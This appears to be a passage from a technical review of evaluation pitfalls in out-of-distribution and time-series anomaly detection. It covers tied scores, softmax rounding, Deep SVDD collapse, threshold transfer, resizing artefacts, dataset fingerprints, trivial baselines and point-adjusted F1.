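A comes first on all five sets, but B comes first if the tester drops two of the easy ones. A has an advantage of 0.015 on each easy set, and B has an advantage of 0.05 on the hard set, which outweighs A's total advantage on three easy sets but not on four. Adding sets on which both detectors are nearly perfect can therefore reverse a ranking without adding any information about hard inputs.

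Averaging ranks instead of scores makes this worse in one respect, because a rank doesn't record the size of a difference. A has rank 1 on four of the five sets and an average rank of 1.2, against 1.8 for B. It would keep those ranks even if its lead on each easy set shrank from 0.015 to 0.0001, although the average AUROC would then favour B. A's actual lead on the easy sets still matters to a user who expects mostly easy OOD inputs, since A puts 0.5% of pairs in the wrong order there and B puts 2%. An average implies some mixture of inputs, and the number of available datasets of each kind is a poor reason for choosing that mixture. In the detector ranking of Krumpl and colleagues, for example, near-OOD sets carry a quarter of the weight.

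In the Fi-ImageNet-1k study, the list of names from WordNet had an average FPR95 of 47.2% over 13 older test sets, compared with 58.3% for GPT-5.4's list of near relatives, so WordNet looks better by 11 points. Yet the near relatives did better on five of the 13 sets, and Rozumnyi and colleagues describe all five as derived from ImageNet. The plants set alone, which WordNet's list had almost saturated at 1.2%, accounted for 3 of the 11 points. Adding Fi-ImageNet-1k as a fourteenth set would reduce WordNet's lead only to 9 points, although the near relatives are 16 points better on it.

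## What the metrics can hide

An average over several test sets can mislead even when every number in it is correct. A single AUROC or FPR95 can also mislead, sometimes because of one character in the code that computes it.

### Tied scores

If a detector gives every input an anomaly score of 0.3, every pair is a tie and AUROC should be 0.5. Written as a formula, the definition in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) is:

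```
AUROC = P(s_OOD > s_ID) + ½ · P(s_OOD = s_ID)
```

AUROC counts a tie between an ID input and an OOD input as half a success. If every input has the same score, code that compares scores with ≥ and omits this half credit returns 1 instead of 0.5, and code that uses > alone returns 0. If half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs share one score, a quarter of the pairs are ties, and counting them as full successes adds 0.125 to the AUROC.

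The area under the curve can also be computed without comparing pairs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses one threshold for each distinct score and joins the resulting points with straight lines. When all scores are equal, the only points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the area under the line between them is 0.5, so this method handles ties correctly.

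FPR95 has no such correction. If the code uses the 95th percentile of the ID scores as its threshold, the threshold here is 0.3. If it accepts scores up to and including 0.3, it accepts every OOD input, and FPR95 is 100%. If it accepts only scores below 0.3, it accepts no OOD inputs, and FPR95 is 0%, the best possible value. This mistake is easy to spot if the code also prints the share of ID inputs it accepted, because that is 0% too.

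### Probabilities that round to one

The softmax baseline can produce ties through rounding. For two classes whose logits differ by g, the larger probability is:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))
```

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. The sum in the denominator rounds to exactly 1 if e^(−g) is at most half that step:

```
e^(−g) ≤ 2⁻²⁴,   so   g ≥ 24 · ln 2 ≈ 16.6
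```

By the same arithmetic, the limit is a gap of about 7.6 in the common 16-bit format and 36.7 in 64 bits. In 32 bits, two images with gaps of 17 and 30 both get an anomaly score of 1 − 1 = 0. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that once the top probability has rounded to 1, raising the largest logit further does not change that probability. The difference between the two images is lost when the code adds a tiny number to 1, since a 32-bit number can hold e⁻¹⁷ or e⁻³⁰ by itself. Adding up the probabilities of the other classes, instead of subtracting the largest from 1, would give the two images different scores.

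Such rounding is common. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it affected roughly 30–40% of tokens in language-model training, often predictable ones such as formatting. Jaeger and colleagues found it in image classifiers when the softmax baseline got much worse after they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space. Returning to 32 bits did not fully solve the problem. The table shows how well the baseline separated wrong from correct predictions on ID images.

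| Network and data | Top probability rounded to 1 in 32 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS (from ImageNet) | 52.6% | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Vision transformer, CAMELYON (medical images) | 14.5% | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 0.937 | 0.937 |

These figures are for error detection, though Jaeger and colleagues expect the same problem in OOD detection with vision transformers. The effect there depends on how many OOD inputs also have confidences that round to 1. If none do, every OOD input still gets a higher OOD score than the ID inputs that round to 1, and AUROC is unaffected. If 82% of ID inputs and a hypothetical 10% of OOD inputs round to 1, 8.2% of the ID-OOD pairs are ties, which can move AUROC by up to 0.041 in either direction. A new detector could beat the softmax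 baseline by that much just because it doesn't use a softmax.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting logits to 64 bits, or dividing them by a temperature, before the softmax. Converting to 32 bits isn't always enough. With a sigmoid function, which is equivalent to a two-class softmax, logits of 17 and 18 both give exactly 1 in 32 bits. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025), on the same problem in ranking search results, argues that different 16-bit logits always give different scores after conversion to 32 bits and a sigmoid. Its argument sets an upper limit on the difference between two scores, but proving the claim would require a lower limit.

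### Networks that map everything to one point

In Deep SVDD, ties can come from the training objective itself. For a network G with weights W, *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) writes the loss as:

```
L(W) = (1/N) Σ_i ‖G(x_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²
```

The first term of the loss is the average squared distance of the network's outputs from the centre c, and the second penalises large weights. Neither can be negative. If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output for every input. If that output happens to be c, the loss is zero, its lowest possible value, even though the network has learned nothing. Nothing in the loss prevents this, because there are no abnormal examples to keep away from the centre.

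The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) lists the precautions that the developers of Deep SVDD recommended:

- The centre stays fixed during training. Otherwise, it could move to wherever the zero-weight network sends its inputs. For the same reason, it must not start there.
- The network has no bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's output. With zero weights and a final bias equal to c, the network would send every input to c, wherever c was.
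- The activation functions are unbounded. A bounded unit stuck at its maximum outputs a constant, which the next layer can use as a bias.

These precautions have drawbacks. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) notes that leaving out biases can make the learned features worse. One of its alternatives is to have the network also learn several classification tasks with random labels, which it can't do if it maps all inputs to the same point. *DASVDD* (2021) instead requires a second network to reconstruct each input from its features, so the centre can be trained too. However, a poorly chosen weight on the reconstruction can let one of the two goals dominate the other. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the weaknesses of the original method.

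A complete collapse is easy to notice because all scores are equal, but a partial one may not affect AUROC at all. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if training shrinks every distance from the centre by a factor of a million, AUROC stays the same until rounding creates ties.

### What a perfect AUROC leaves open

A reported AUROC of 1.000 may be rounded. With 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD inputs, there are 100 million pairs of one ID and one OOD input. Up to 50,000 of these pairs can be in the wrong order and the AUROC will still round to 1.000. Five OOD inputs could therefore have scored as more normal than every ID input.

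Even if no pair is in the wrong order, the number of inputs limits the conclusion. Suppose a detector misses none of 10,000 OOD inputs. The highest miss rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies:

```
(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%
```

At that rate, the detector would miss 300 of every million such inputs. With only 655 OOD images, as in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the limit would be 0.46%. Both limits apply only to OOD inputs from the same source as the test images.

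How many alarms are real also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Take the FPR95 of 1.2% that the best detector reached on the iNaturalist plants, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is OOD. At that threshold, the detector flags 98.8% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Among 100,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| ID | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

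Of the 5,094 alarms, 99 (1.9%) are real. In a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the share would be 95%. A better ranking doesn't help at the same threshold, because a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would still raise 4,995 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the threshold would have to accept about 99.9% of ID inputs. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs would be accepted at that threshold.

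*What Information Matters?* (2026) likewise warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. But it defines FPR95 the other way round, as the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found both definitions in the literature, and some papers that didn't say which they used. The two definitions can give very different values. In the six-input example with the blurrier frog, FPR95 was 100%. Under the definition in *What Information Matters?*, a threshold that catches all three house numbers flags only the frog, one of the three ID inputs, so FPR95 is 33%.

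### Thresholds that don't transfer

Suppose ID photographs score between 0.1 and 0.2, OOD images score between 0.3 and 0.4, and the detector's threshold is 0.25. If a new camera adds 0.2 to every score, AUROC stays at 1, but the detector now flags every ID photograph as OOD. AUROC misses this failure because it depends only on how the scores rank against one another, not on how they compare with a threshold set earlier.

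Even a small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger rise in the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) simulates ID and OOD scores using two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 4 and means 10.5 apart, then moves the ID mean 0.5 closer to the OOD mean. The threshold lets 5% of OOD inputs pass as ID. These settings imply that the share of ID inputs flagged rises from 16% to 20%, while AUROC falls only from 0.968 to 0.961.

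Real detectors do respond to changes in ID images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that corrupting ImageNet images changed the scores of every detector it tested, even though the images' labels still applied. Jaeger and colleagues used held-out images to set a threshold on a confidence score for a CIFAR-100 classifier, aiming to keep the error rate among accepted inputs below 15%. The threshold worked almost exactly as intended on new images of the same kind, but did not reliably keep the error rate below 15% on corrupted images.

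*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found only a small effect when it added noise to the CIFAR-10 images in its tests. However, its detector adapts to the inputs it receives, and the experiment covered only one type of corruption, so the result doesn't show that a fixed threshold would still have worked.

### Measuring the gap between scores

A wide gap between ID and OOD scores would leave more room for such changes. AUROC doesn't measure the gap's width, since it is 1 whether the gap is 0.001 or 0.9. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores from two models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. One model is better on every standard metric, but the other separates the two datasets more clearly, so its performance changes less when the threshold moves. They argue that a user may prefer the second model.

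Their own metric, AUTC (area under the threshold curve), requires scores between 0 and 1. For each threshold t, it takes the share of ID inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed, then averages the areas under the two curves:

```
AUTC = ½ · [ ∫₀¹ P(s_ID > t) dt + ∫₀¹ P(s_OOD ≤ t) dt ]
```

Lower is better. A value of 0 means that all ID inputs score 0 and all OOD inputs score 1, and an uninformative detector gets 0.5. The first integral equals the mean ID score and the second equals one minus the mean OOD score, so the formula simplifies to:

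```
AUTC = ½ · (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)
```

AUTC therefore depends only on the two means and does not measure how much the scores overlap. Suppose detector A gives every ID input 0.45 and every OOD input 0.55. Its AUROC is 1 and its AUTC is 0.45. Detector B gives 0 to 70% of ID inputs and 1 to the rest, and gives 1 to 70% of OOD inputs and 0 to the rest. Its AUTC is better, at 0.30, but its AUROC is only 0.70, and any threshold between 0 and 1 misclassifies 30% of both groups.

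The same conflict appears in real results from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a classifier whose output layer accounts for an input's distance from the training data. Both used CIFAR-10 as ID data. For two of the study's OOD sets, the table shows the share of OOD images missed at two thresholds. The first threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The second makes the two error rates equal on CIFAR-100, which served as validation data.

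| | ODIN, TinyImageNet | ODIN, SVHN | SNGP, TinyImageNet | SNGP, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.974 | 0.991 |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.404 | 0.264 | 0.183 |
| Missed, CIFAR-10 threshold | 4.3% | 50.9% | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| Missed, CIFAR-100 threshold | 0.5% | 17.0% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

The results in the table are a good reason to keep one threshold for all OOD sets. With the threshold based on CIFAR-10, ODIN misses 50.9% of SVHN images. If the tester could choose a separate threshold for SVHN that made both error rates equal, each would be 18.5%. The CIFAR-100 threshold reduces the misses, but ODIN then flags 19.6% of ID images instead of 5%.

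The case for AUTC is weaker. On TinyImageNet, SNGP has a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN but misses three times as many images at the CIFAR-10 threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that, for each model, changing the threshold has more effect on the OOD set with the higher AUTC. But this doesn't hold between models, since ODIN's miss rate on TinyImageNet changes by only 4 points and SNGP's by 11.

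AUTC also depends on how the scores are scaled, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Passing detector A's scores through a steep S-shaped curve could turn 0.45 into 0.01 and 0.55 into 0.99. This would cut its AUTC from 0.45 to 0.01, yet every decision would stay the same if the threshold were transformed in the same way. Energy and Mahalanobis scores aren't confined to the range 0 to 1, so a tester must rescale them first. If ID scores average 1 and OOD scores average 5, dividing by a maximum of 10 gives an AUTC of 0.30. A single image with a score of 100 would raise the divisor to 100 and the AUTC to about 0.48.

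Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, found that a metric closely related to AUTC gave odd rankings. They integrated the share of anomalies flagged minus the share of normal inputs flagged over all thresholds, which equals 1 − 2 × AUTC. On two datasets of factory photographs, this metric ranked the detector SuperSimpleNet first both times, although it was sixth and ninth by AUROC. They attribute such results to thresholds that nobody would use, where the detector flags nearly everything or nearly nothing.

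Their alternative averages the same difference over a narrower range of thresholds, which they derive only from the scores of normal data. The range starts somewhat above the median and ends where an estimate of the distribution's tail predicts 1% false alarms. Multiplying all scores by the same factor stretches this range too, so the result doesn't change. This solves only part of the scaling problem, because a nonlinear transformation can still change the result. The evidence that the new rankings are better is limited, since it rests largely on how well the detectors' outlines of defects match the true ones in a few example images.

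### Familiar images that the classifier gets wrong

An AUROC can also hide which ID inputs a detector flags. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained on data with some wrong labels. It measured separately how well each detector distinguished OOD images from correctly classified ID images and from misclassified ones. The softmax baseline had a median AUROC of about 0.5 against misclassified ID images, so it typically could not tell them from OOD images. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 0.6 on this comparison: GRAM, ViM, the Mahalanobis detector and its multi-layer version.

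This helps explain why more accurate classifiers often appeared better at OOD detection. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 against correctly classified ID images and 0.50 against misclassified ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.93 with a classifier that is 95% accurate but 0.77 with one that is 60% accurate, even though its AUROC against each group is the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that AUROC against misclassified images hardly depended on classifier accuracy for any detector.

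Krumpl and colleagues later found less confusion between misclassified ID images and OOD images. On their 56 ImageNet networks, the softmax baseline separated the two at well above chance. Across all detectors, the performance gap between correctly classified and misclassified ID images was about 10 points, and detectors that did well against one group mostly did well against the other. These networks were trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels, whereas most of the 396 earlier classifiers were trained on deliberately noisy ones. The OOD sets and architectures also differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

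Flagging misclassified images also isn't clearly a fault. Jaeger and colleagues argue that most OOD papers claim to prevent a classifier's silent errors, yet detectors score better on the usual test if they let misclassified ID images through. They propose measuring the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, and leaving misclassified ID images out of tests on new classes. In their comparison, which included corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes, no method consistently beat the softmax baseline. Methods from OOD research did best mainly on far-OOD data.

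Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well three detectors separate correct from incorrect predictions on ID images. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.848, the nearest-neighbour detector 0.632 and GRAM 0.500, which is chance level. GRAM therefore performs consistently in OOD tests but cannot warn of errors on familiar classes, and a user who needs both would have to run a second detector.

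## Tests with detectors that learn nothing

A correctly computed AUROC measures how well a detector separates two sets of inputs, but not which difference between them the detector responded to. One way to investigate is to run the same test with a trivial detector, which has no learned features and computes its anomaly score from simple statistics of the input, such as average brightness. If the trivial detector separates the two sets almost perfectly, the test doesn't require recognising any objects, so a network's high score on it is no evidence that the network recognised unfamiliar content.

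Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, use a hypothetical example to show how a trivial solution weakens the evidence from a benchmark score. A published classifier distinguished two mosquito species in images with 97.8% accuracy. Suppose one line of code reached 100% on the same images, perhaps because the images of one species were in colour and those of the other in black and white. Nobody would think that the code was a useful tool for entomologists. The original classifier might still be good, but its 97.8% would be much weaker evidence of that.

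A trivial detector's success doesn't show that a given network relied on the same statistic. The network may have responded to the objects and ignored the brightness. A tester could check by changing only the brightness and seeing whether the network's scores change. A trivial detector's failure is also limited evidence, because it rules out only one statistic. An image's compressed file size might still reveal the correct label, as might a name that appears in only some of the prompts in a test of language models.

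### The smoothness of a photograph

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, built a trivial detector for the resized LSUN and ImageNet pictures that had become popular OOD sets for CIFAR-10. They had noticed artificial noise in these pictures. Their detector uses total variation, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and compares it with the average over the training images:

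```
TV(x) = Σ ‖x(i) − x(j)‖²      over all pairs (i, j) of neighbouring pixels

s(x) = | TV(x) − average TV of the training images |
```

A picture of clear sky has a low total variation and a grainy picture has a high one. Because of the absolute value, an image gets a high anomaly score if it is much smoother or much rougher than the average training image. If the average total variation of the training images is 100, for example, images with total variations of 70 and 130 both score 30. The detector uses only this average from CIFAR-10.

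| OOD set, with CIFAR-10 as ID | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| Resized LSUN | 0.957 |
| Resized ImageNet | 0.905 |
| SVHN | 0.859 |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.521 |
| LSUN (FIX) | 0.441 |

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) tested three detectors that use a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. On resized LSUN, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.914, energy 0.942 and ODIN 0.946, all below the smoothness score. On SVHN, the three detectors scored between 0.910 and 0.920, only five or six points above the smoothness score. The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but the resized LSUN results give no evidence that any of these detectors needed its network.

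The comparison also illustrates why the test cannot establish whether a network used a shortcut. If the softmax baseline had fully used the difference in smoothness, its AUROC should have been about as high as the smoothness score's. It was lower, which suggests that the baseline used the difference only partly or not at all.

The two sets marked FIX are replacements that Tack and colleagues made with a standard resizing function. LSUN (FIX) has 1,000 images from each of ten LSUN classes. ImageNet (FIX) has 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, minus four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as ambulances and airliners. The smoothness score is close to chance on both. However, the replacements contain newly sampled images, not the old ones resized again, so some of the drop could come from the change in images.

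An AUROC of 0.441 means that in about 56% of pairs, the LSUN (FIX) image was closer to the training average than the CIFAR-10 test image was. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC only to 0.559. Smoothness therefore separates the two datasets poorly in either direction, and a detector that scores highly on LSUN (FIX) must be using something else.

### How shrinking a picture adds noise

Tack and colleagues attribute the noise to "broken image operations" but don't name one. A likely cause is nearest-neighbour resizing, which shrinks a picture by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest. The grids below compare it with averaging on an image of thin, bright diagonal lines, where 0 is black and 8 is bright. Both methods halve the image's width and height. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 block, while averaging uses the mean of all four pixels.

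```
Original          Top-left pixel      Average

0 0 8 0 0 8       0 8 0               2 2 4
0 8 0 0 8 0       8 0 0               2 4 2
8 0 0 8 0 0       0 0 8               4 2 2
0 0 8 0 0 8
0 8 0 0 8 0
8 0 0 8 0 0
```

The lines are too close together for the small grid. Whether a kept pixel is bright depends on whether a line crosses the corner of its block, so the bright pixels in the middle grid form a pattern that wasn't in the original, an effect called aliasing. Averaging also leaves a false pattern, but a much fainter one, because neighbouring pixels differ by at most 2 instead of 8. The total variation, summed over horizontal and vertical neighbours, is 512 for the middle grid and 32 for the right one.

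The effect is stronger in real benchmarks because the pictures shrink much further. Reducing a photograph from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32 in this way keeps one pixel in 64. Leaves, fabric and brickwork turn into specks, and a detector that responds to specks can pick out the shrunken photograph regardless of its subject.

Anirudh and Thiagarajan isolated the effect by resizing the same 10,000 LSUN images with four methods from Pillow, an image-processing library. They found that the nearest-neighbour version was the most similar to the resized LSUN set in common use. The table gives FPR95 for that version and for the bilinear one, which blends neighbouring pixels. The other two methods, bicubic and Lanczos, gave results within four points of bilinear. AMP, their own detector, compares each image with several random training images and measures how much the resulting predictions disagree.

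| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID, nearest-neighbour | CIFAR-10 as ID, bilinear | CIFAR-100 as ID, nearest-neighbour | CIFAR-100 as ID, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 41.5% | 47.8% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| GRAM | 1.8% | 46.2% | 38.7% | 78.1% |
| AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 51.1% | 75.4% |

All four detectors did better on the nearest-neighbour version. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, GRAM beat the softmax baseline by 40 points on that version and by less than 2 on the bilinear one. A paper that used only the older nearest-neighbour resizing would have reported a large advance that almost disappears when the same photographs are resized bilinearly.

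This is stronger evidence than a trivial detector can provide, because it concerns the network-based detectors themselves. Only the resizing changed, so GRAM's near-perfect result depended on it. GRAM uses a network's earlier layers, which may make it more sensitive to fine texture. The softmax baseline lost only 6 points in the same comparison, so the effect of a shortcut can vary greatly between detectors.

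### Dataset fingerprints

Better resizing removes the specks but not every trace of an image's origin. Years before these experiments, Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 well-known datasets an image came from, and it did far better than chance. Liu and He later did the same with three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network was right 84.7% of the time, whereas 20 human experts averaged 45.4% and guessing would give 33%. Even a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. It seems unlikely that such a small network understood the content of the images better than the experts did.

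Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace much of this ability to differences in original image size between the collections. A classifier receives every image at 224 × 224 pixels, so an image that was 100 pixels wide becomes blurry when enlarged, while one that was 640 pixels wide stays sharp when shrunk. They trained three kinds of network to identify which collection an image came from and varied the input.

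| Input | Accuracy of the three networks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 84.2% to 86.5% |
| Images first shrunk to 112 × 112, then enlarged to 224 × 224 | 68.4% to 71.6% |
| Residual images | 88.5% to 89.4% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou made residual images by resizing each picture to 224 × 224 pixels, resizing it back to its original dimensions and taking the difference between the result and the original. The residual contains what the picture lost in resizing. All three networks identified the source more accurately from the residuals than from the original pictures.

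The residuals can contain more than resizing artefacts. A large photograph loses fine detail on the round trip, so its residual can include the outlines of objects. A picture that was already smaller than 224 pixels should lose very little, leaving a nearly blank residual that reveals its original size. The networks could have used either clue.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also tested the networks trained on ordinary images on 1,000 generated, meaningless textures. When the textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When they were 640 × 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% to CC. Changing only the size therefore changed many of the networks' answers.

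This matters for every benchmark that uses one dataset as ID and another as OOD, because the source of each image then determines its label. Any consistent difference in size, compression or camera could be a clue to the label, and removing one clue may leave others, a problem Saleknia and Sabokrou compare to Whac-a-Mole. Holding out classes from a single dataset largely avoids this problem, and so does looking for OOD images inside ImageNet's validation set, as Rozumnyi and colleagues did.

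Naming an image's source dataset is different from detecting OOD inputs, however. The networks in these experiments trained on images labelled by source, so training rewarded the use of any clue that identified the source. A post-hoc detector has no such labels and may never respond to the fingerprint. Another result from Saleknia and Sabokrou supports this caution. They enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds plausible detail, then used DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, to try to tell the enlarged versions from the originals.

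| Method | Saw labels for the two versions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining part of DINOv2 | Yes | 95.4% |
| Linear classifier on its unchanged features | Yes | 76.6% |
| Nearest neighbours in its unchanged features | Yes | 65.3% |
| Clustering its unchanged features | No | 50.0% |

The features contained the clue, but the method without labels performed at chance. A fingerprint is therefore a greater threat when a detector has trained on outliers that share it with the OOD test set, because those outliers act somewhat like labels. For a detector that has seen only ID data, the fingerprint might explain a high score, but this needs a separate check.

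### One line of code for a time series

The most extensive use of trivial detectors is in a neighbouring field, time-series anomaly detection, where a detector has to flag the abnormal parts of a sequence of measurements, such as a server's traffic or a patient's pulse. Wu and Keogh call such a problem trivial if one line of MATLAB code can solve it using only basic operations, such as means, maxima and differences between successive values. They examined popular benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, as well as a set of recordings from 28 servers.

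For Yahoo's 367 series, they used variations on one rule. It flags a reading x_t if the jump from the previous reading is unusually large:

```
|x_t − x_(t−1)| > u · m_t + c · d_t + b
```

Here m_t and d_t are the mean and standard deviation of the jump sizes over a window of k readings, u is 0 or 1, and c and b are constants. For example, the invented readings 5, 6, 5, 14, 5, 6 have jumps of 1, 1, 9, 9 and 1. With u and c at 0 and b at 5, the rule flags the jumps to and from 14. A second version omits the absolute value and flags only the jump up.

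With suitable settings, the rule solved 316 of the 367 series, or 86.1%. It solved 44 of the 67 series of real data and 272 of the other 300. For 193 series, Wu and Keogh needed only the constant b, so the size or direction of a single jump was enough to identify the anomalies.

But they found the settings by trying many combinations on each series and comparing the results with the correct answers, and they acknowledge that such settings would normally have to come from training data. The 86.1% is therefore the share of series for which some combination works, and a detector that had to choose its settings in advance would probably solve fewer. The result still undermines the benchmark as a test of complex models, because the anomalies in most of its series are large, isolated jumps.

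The NASA data were even easier. In about half the examples, the anomaly changes the values by several orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly becomes constant, which code can flag by checking for three equal readings in a row. Wu and Keogh estimate that perhaps 10% of the NASA examples are mildly challenging.

Some shortcuts don't depend on the measurements. Many recordings end soon after a machine fails, so a detector that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right on the Yahoo data. Wu and Keogh also found doubtful labels. A widely used series of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. They identified at least seven other events, such as Independence Day, that seemed to deserve a label as much, and a detector that flagged those would have looked worse than one that flagged nothing.

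### Random scores that look excellent

A scoring rule can make even random output look skilful. Many papers on time series report F1, which combines the share of flagged readings that are anomalous with the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags. With TP for correctly flagged readings, FP for false alarms and FN for misses:

```
F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)
```

A common variant called point adjustment counts every reading in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. Suppose a series has 10,000 readings, of which 500 in a row are anomalous, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. On average, it flags 5 anomalous readings and 95 normal ones:

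```
Without adjustment:   2 · 5   / (2 · 5   + 95 + 495) ≈ 0.02
With adjustment:      2 · 500 / (2 · 500 + 95 + 0)   ≈ 0.91
```

The chance of hitting the anomalous stretch at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) confirmed the effect on synthetic data, where random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.891 at the best threshold. This score is degenerate in the strict sense because the detector has no access to the data.

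Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that much simpler baselines matched or beat the leading recent deep-learning detectors. One baseline flags any reading outside the range seen in training, and another uses only the overall magnitude of all the sensor readings at one moment. The others include nearest-neighbour distance and basic neural networks.

They also replaced trained deep models with linear models built to imitate them, and the linear models performed about as well. This is more direct evidence about the networks than the performance of a separate trivial detector. The linear models could still behave differently from the originals on other data, but on these benchmarks, anything else the deep models had learned added almost nothing to their scores.

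### Replies and newer benchmarks

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning the four older benchmarks and released the UCR Anomaly Archive to replace them. Each of its 250 series has one anomaly, which the detector must locate. Some anomalies are natural, and Wu and Keogh confirmed these with independent evidence. For example, an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time showed that a slight irregularity in a pulse signal was an abnormal heartbeat. Wu and Keogh created the other anomalies artificially. In recordings of a person with a limp, they replaced one right-foot step with a left-foot step, and nine out of ten volunteers found the change by eye. The archive deliberately includes a few problems that one line of code can solve, because some real faults are that obvious.

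*Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022) kept using the server recordings, despite criticism of the older data, because they track many quantities at once and add variety to the tests. The researchers also inspected the recordings and found most labels accurate. This answers the complaint about labels but not the one about easy anomalies, since a correctly labelled anomaly can still be trivial to find.

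In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos argued that easy anomalies need not disqualify a dataset, because sophisticated methods can fail even on simple cases. That is a good reason to keep such series, but it applies only to failures. The user learns something important about a detector that misses an enormous jump, but finding the jump shows only that the detector can do what one line of code can.

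Liu and Paparrizos also criticised the UCR archive because its series, each with a single and often artificial anomaly, are unlike most real recordings, and because its labels may miss other suspicious stretches. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) adds that every series in the archive tracks only one quantity, whereas many machines have dozens of sensors.

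Their own benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series, 200 of them with several sensors, from 40 datasets. Four people checked the series for known flaws and used existing detectors to help judge the labels. Using detectors this way could favour anomalies they can already find, although the procedure also allows for correctly labelled anomalies that are hard to detect. A separate set of series for choosing settings prevents the kind of search that produced the 86.1% on Yahoo's data.

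TSB-AD still contains easy series. Its project page, *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), lists 259 of Yahoo's 367 series as retained. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 with one line of code, so at least 208 of the retained series are ones they solved. Liu and Paparrizos use only a sample of the series from large collections such as Yahoo's in the final evaluation, so that these collections don't dominate the results. Among the 40 detectors they compared, statistical methods and simpler networks often beat more advanced ones, though neural networks showed promise on series with several sensors.

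Researchers have adopted the newer benchmarks, but not always with better metrics. *PaAno+* (2026) uses TSB-AD, which excludes point adjustment. *Zeus* (2026) tests a new general-purpose time-series model on the UCR archive but still reports point-adjusted F1. Point adjustment inflates scores less on this archive because the anomalies are short, but it still inflates them. In a typical series of 30,000 readings with an anomaly of about 100, a detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 63% chance of hitting the anomaly. If it does, its adjusted F1 is about 0.40.

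Random output scores much lower under the archive's original rule, which only requires a detector to locate the anomaly. The typical anomaly takes up 0.34% of its series, so a random guess will rarely land on it. Under this rule, GDFlex, the best method in *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), scored 72.8 out of 100 over all 250 series, well ahead of every method that reconstructs the signal with a neural network. That is far above guessing and leaves room for a better detector to score clearly higher.

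## Why generative models pass one pairing and fail its reverse

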